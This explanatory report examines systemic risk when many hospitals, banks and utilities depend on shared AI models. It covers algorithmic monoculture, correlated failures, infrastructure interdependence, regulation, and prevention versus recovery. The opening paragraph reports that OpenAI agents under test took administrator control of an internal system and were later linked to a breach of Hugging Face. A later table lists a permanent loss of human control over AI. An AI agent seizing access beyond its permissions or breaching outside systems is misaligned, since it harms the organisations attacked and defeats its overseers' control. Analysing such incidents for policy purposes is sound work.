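OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, so a legal deadline for reporting the breach would have made little difference. Reporting an earlier incident might have helped. On 5 July, responders knew that agents under test had taken administrator control of an internal system, the equivalent of a serious near miss in aviation. If the law had required OpenAI to report that incident within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, whereas a 15-day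 deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

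## Society's dependence on shared AI systems

An incident report usually describes an accident at one organisation. But when many hospitals, banks or utilities use the same AI model or cloud provider, one fault can cause accidents at all of them on the same day.

### The same failure rate with a different result

Suppose each of a hundred hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its AI triage tool on any given day. On average, one hospital a day loses its tool, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, there are no failures on about 37% of days, and five or more hospitals lose their tools on the same day only about once a year. If every failure comes from one shared cause, all hundred hospitals lose their tools on about one day in a hundred, and none do on the other days.

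A hospital could not tell from its own records whether its failures were independent or shared with other hospitals, because it would have three or four bad days a year in either case. But a hospital that fails alone can send its patients to the other 99, which is impossible when all 100 fail together. If harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals that fail on the same day, two failures do four times as much harm as one. The average daily harm is then about 2 units if failures are independent and 100 if they share a cause. It is still about 12 if only a tenth of each hospital's failures come from the shared cause. The square is an arbitrary choice, but shared failures do more harm on average under any rule that makes each additional failure on the same day more harmful than the last.

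Using several suppliers helps, but the number of suppliers alone can be misleading. With four independent suppliers that serve 25 hospitals each, the average harm falls from 100 to about 26. If one of the four serves 70 hospitals and the others serve ten each, the average harm is about 52. If all four run their models on the same cloud, a cloud failure still reaches every hospital.

### Algorithmic monoculture

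Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. People often assume that sharing an algorithm improves decisions in normal times and worsens them only after a shock.

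In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

A simpler version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one nurse, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are equally good. Each hospital's managers put her at the top of their list half the time, independently of the other hospital, and otherwise rank her near the bottom. A vendor's tool puts her at the top 70% of the time, but it gives both hospitals the same list. This table gives one hospital's chance of hiring her.

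| | Other hospital uses its managers | Other hospital uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **This hospital uses its managers** | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| **This hospital uses the tool** | 52.5% | 35% |

Each hospital does better with the tool, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, down from 37.5%. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because two groups of managers used to assess her separately and now both hospitals rely on the tool's single assessment.

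Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies to many kinds of ranking that meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms would choose even though they would do better without it. But a shared algorithm can also help. In the nursing example, a tool that ranked the best applicant first 80% of the time would leave both hospitals better off.

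Later work suggests that the loss is often small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is at most modest when firms choose freely whether to adopt the common technology. It also points out that a shared system could combine many algorithms. In the cases it compared, such a system did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm came a more distant third.

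This is a good reply to the claim that sharing must reduce accuracy. However, a combined system benefits from independent estimates, and AI models often make the same mistakes. The reply also concerns only the quality of decisions while the system is working. If every hospital uses the same combined system, a bad update could disable it everywhere.

Sharing AI systems can also concentrate errors on the same people. Suppose three hospitals each misjudge 5% of patients. If their mistakes are independent, a patient who visits all three has a one in 8,000 chance of being misjudged every time. If they use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in 20, and her second and third opinions don't help. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation and tests whether shared components make it worse. Sharing training data reliably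 made it worse, with larger effects on individuals than on groups. The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, because the method of adaptation made a significant difference. A regulator therefore can't infer whether two tools will fail the same patients just from knowing that they are built on the same model.

### Infrastructure that depends on AI, and AI that depends on infrastructure

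The stakes are higher in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water and transport whose failure would endanger many people. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how AI and this infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and the data centres that run AI need power, water and telecommunications.

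Dependence on a shared AI system can block recovery from a failure. Suppose a utility uses a cloud-based model to plan how to restore power after a blackout, and the data centre that runs the model is inside the affected area. The data centre's generators have fuel for a day. If repairs take longer, the utility will lose the model it needs to restore the data centre's power. The AWS outage involved a milder form of this problem, because the software that managed virtual computers needed the failed database to keep track of its servers.

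Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving people with fewer chances to step in or reverse course. The loss can happen quickly. If a fifth of the nurses who can sort patients by hand leave each year and the hospital trains no replacements, about a third remain after five years, though the hospital's outage plan might still rely on nurses to take over.

They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water, which is more serious than the unnecessary fraud alert that a failed model at a bank might cause. They make recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, and urge them to act now, before AI is so embedded that changing course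 becomes impractical or too expensive. The point about timing is convincing, at least for human skills, because a hospital can keep its nurses in practice far more cheaply than it can rebuild the skill after the last experienced nurse has retired.

The amount of human control to keep will vary between services. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) examines AI that monitors, maintains and supports decisions in critical infrastructure. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that systems designed to handle statistically describable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures outside their training assumptions. They therefore want firm limits on what AI may do by itself, and they match four modes of human oversight to different sectors according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. The paper does not test this framework, but it fits the evidence from aviation,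 where automation tended to hand over control when conditions were at their worst.

Different AI systems can also depend on the same physical infrastructure. According to Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, Iranian drones struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Using different models gives two banks little protection from such an attack if both models run in the same building.

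### What regulators know and what they require

It is hard to say how concentrated the use of AI is. Finance has some of the most developed monitoring, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that efforts to monitor AI there were still at an early stage (FSB, 2025). It is concerned about criticality (how much a bank needs a service), concentration (how many banks use the same supplier) and substitutability (how easily they could switch). Authorities lack data and standard categories, and the FSB regards dependence on outside suppliers as particularly difficult to monitor. Regulators may therefore be unable to analyse real banks' dependence on their suppliers in the way the earlier example did for a hundred hospitals and four suppliers.

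Some binding rules already cover part of the problem. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical functions. It also puts the most critical suppliers under direct European oversight. But these exit strategies may not work if a major model fails and every bank tries to move to the same alternative in the same week, because that supplier may not have enough capacity.

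Engineers normally plan an electricity transmission grid to survive the loss of any single large component, such as a generator or a power line. This rule doesn't count a forecasting model as a component, but if dozens of generators follow the same model's forecasts, one error could affect all of them. Grid planners would have to treat the model's failure as a single event with many simultaneous effects, much as nuclear engineers learned to treat a flood.

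Other proposals are less binding or not yet in force. In June 2026, the FSB published a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, but its decisions are not binding. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. Its criteria include whether a disruption would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety, and whether existing rules fail to manage risks across the sector. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) explains that the designation would unlock federal resources. ARI wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to lead, although the Commerce and Treasury departments already have major roles in AI policy.

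Designation would mainly help protect the suppliers. Their customers would still need a way to work without AI. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* focuses more on these customers, arguing that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations draw on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the cybersecurity community. Those participants know the equipment well, but some may also benefit from more spending on it.

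### The case for recovery

Governments have limited money and attention, so they must decide how to divide them between preventing failures and recovering from them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for recovery in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them.

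Wildavsky objected to anticipation mainly because people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur. Guarding against all of them uses up resources that would have helped with the one that does occur. It also stops the experiments from which people learn what is safe. For example, a hospital that refuses to use a triage tool until someone proves it harmless may lose patients whom the tool would have saved, and it will never discover the tool's real faults. Wildavsky still thought prevention suited dangers that people can predict well and know how to counter.

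The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They prefer resilience to policies that restrict who can build powerful models, because they doubt such restrictions could be enforced for long. They also warn that having only a few suppliers creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. This is a serious problem for proposals to make AI safer by limiting it to a few careful companies, which might make fewer mistakes but would affect more people with each one.

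Two RAND papers from 2026 also put resilience at the centre of policy. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues that governments should make the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover their main goal, because experts disagree strongly about AI's future. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from Perrow's theory that accidents will recur, and measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that gains 10 units a year and loses 5 is worse off than one that gains 8 and loses 2, even though the first has more advanced technology. This calculation makes sense as long as a country can recover from each accident.

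The case for recovery also depends on how fast AI spreads. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is reaching nearly every part of life at "breakneck speed". If they are right, institutions will have less time to learn by trial and error than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

### The case for prevention

Trial and error works well if ordinary errors cause most of the total harm, but badly if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases account for much of the total. For example, if a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare, the larger losses cause twice as much total harm as the smaller ones.

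| Size of loss | Incidents per year | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 80 |

The largest incidents happen about once every twelve years, yet they cause more than half of the average annual loss. Five years of records have a 67% chance of including none of them, in which case an analyst would probably underestimate the average by more than half. If a loss ten times as large were a hundred times as rare, small incidents would cause most of the loss and five years of records would give a good estimate. Wars, earthquakes and pandemics are heavy-tailed. Nobody has enough records of AI failures to know whether they are too, but shared dependence makes this more likely because it turns many small failures into a few large ones.

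Irreversible harm is a separate problem. A simple formula shows why faster recovery may not help with it:

expected harm = probability × (permanent damage + damage per hour × hours until recovery).

Suppose an outage does 10 units of permanent damage and 5 more for each of the 18 hours it lasts, or 100 in total. Halving the recovery time cuts the total to 55, which reduces the expected harm almost as much as halving the probability of an outage. If the permanent damage is instead 1,000 units, halving the recovery time reduces the total by only 4%, while halving the probability still halves the expected harm. Small risks of permanent harm also add up. A 1% chance each year of an irrecoverable disaster becomes a 39% chance over fifty years.

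Finally, people can't learn from a failure that destroys their ability to respond to the next one. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash while other aircraft kept flying. The agent breaches of 2026 were also failures that people could study and correct, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face and did not understand their significance, so a company may not learn in time even when it has the chance.

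One weakness in the case for prevention is that almost any activity could lead to disaster in some imagined future. If that were reason enough to forbid an activity, governments would forbid nearly everything. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest targeting only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, using measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved unlikely. They also recommend technologies that help society withstand disruption and recover from it. This is a reasonable compromise, although people will still disagree about which activities could lead to irreversible harm.

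The arguments fit different kinds of harm.

| Harm | Can people reverse it? | Can they learn from the first case? | Where to put most effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's triage tool stops working | Mostly | Yes | Recovery |
| A faulty update gives wrong ranks in 300 hospitals | They can restore the tool but not the lives lost | Yes, at a high cost | Staged updates and practice without the tool |
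| A cyberattack cuts off a region's electricity | Mostly, if the equipment survives | Yes | Security and manual operation |
| Someone uses AI to design a pandemic | No | Too late for many people | Prevention, with vaccines and protective equipment in reserve |
| People permanently lose control of AI systems | No | No | Prevention |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the last row mainly because they consider that outcome speculative. Their opponents consider it plausible enough to justify acting without waiting for evidence from a first case. So the two sides disagree more about how likely irreversible harm is than about how to deal with it.

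Many of the best measures in the middle rows serve both purposes. A staged update prevents most hospitals from receiving a faulty version and leaves them able to help the ones that did. Using suppliers with little in common makes simultaneous failure less likely and gives people an alternative if one fails. But a hospital group with two triage tools has to test and maintain both and train staff on them, and each tool may be slightly worse than the single best one.

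### Who pays for resilience

The OpenAI Foundation says its $25 billion commitment covers two programmes, one for societal resilience and one for life sciences and curing diseases, though Woollaston attributes the whole sum to resilience. The foundation has not said how it will divide the money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the foundation was working to finalise more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about half a percent of the commitment, though the programme had only been running for a few months.

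The foundation has the means to spend more. In a tax filing, OpenAI valued the foundation's shares and other assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, and by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, across all its work.

Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the resilience programme, lists four areas of work: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical systems from cyberattacks, making AI models safer, and studying AI's effects on young people. Much of this is prevention in Wildavsky's sense. Zaremba's examples from the history of electricity, such as insulated wires and independent testing laboratories, are also mostly ways to prevent accidents. The biosecurity work does include disaster preparation, such as protective equipment and medical countermeasures, and the cybersecurity work will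 favour organisations that cannot afford to defend themselves. But none of the four areas covers helping hospitals or utilities keep working when their own AI fails.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI the company has separately committed to provide $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The first recipients will include American water utilities, grid operators, local governments and community banks. Many of them could not otherwise afford this protection, which may prevent serious attacks. But thousands of essential services could come to rely on one company's models for their defence, and a flaw in those models might expose all of them at once. The recipients could limit this risk by keeping some protections that do not depend on OpenAI, such as offline backups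 and valves that staff can turn by hand.

Money from outside the industry is much scarcer. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years, an average of $20 million a year, for work on emerging technologies and security. Protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals is one of the initiative's three areas. Grants like these suit research and better tools, but a hospital's ability to work without AI depends mostly on paying enough trained nurses every year.
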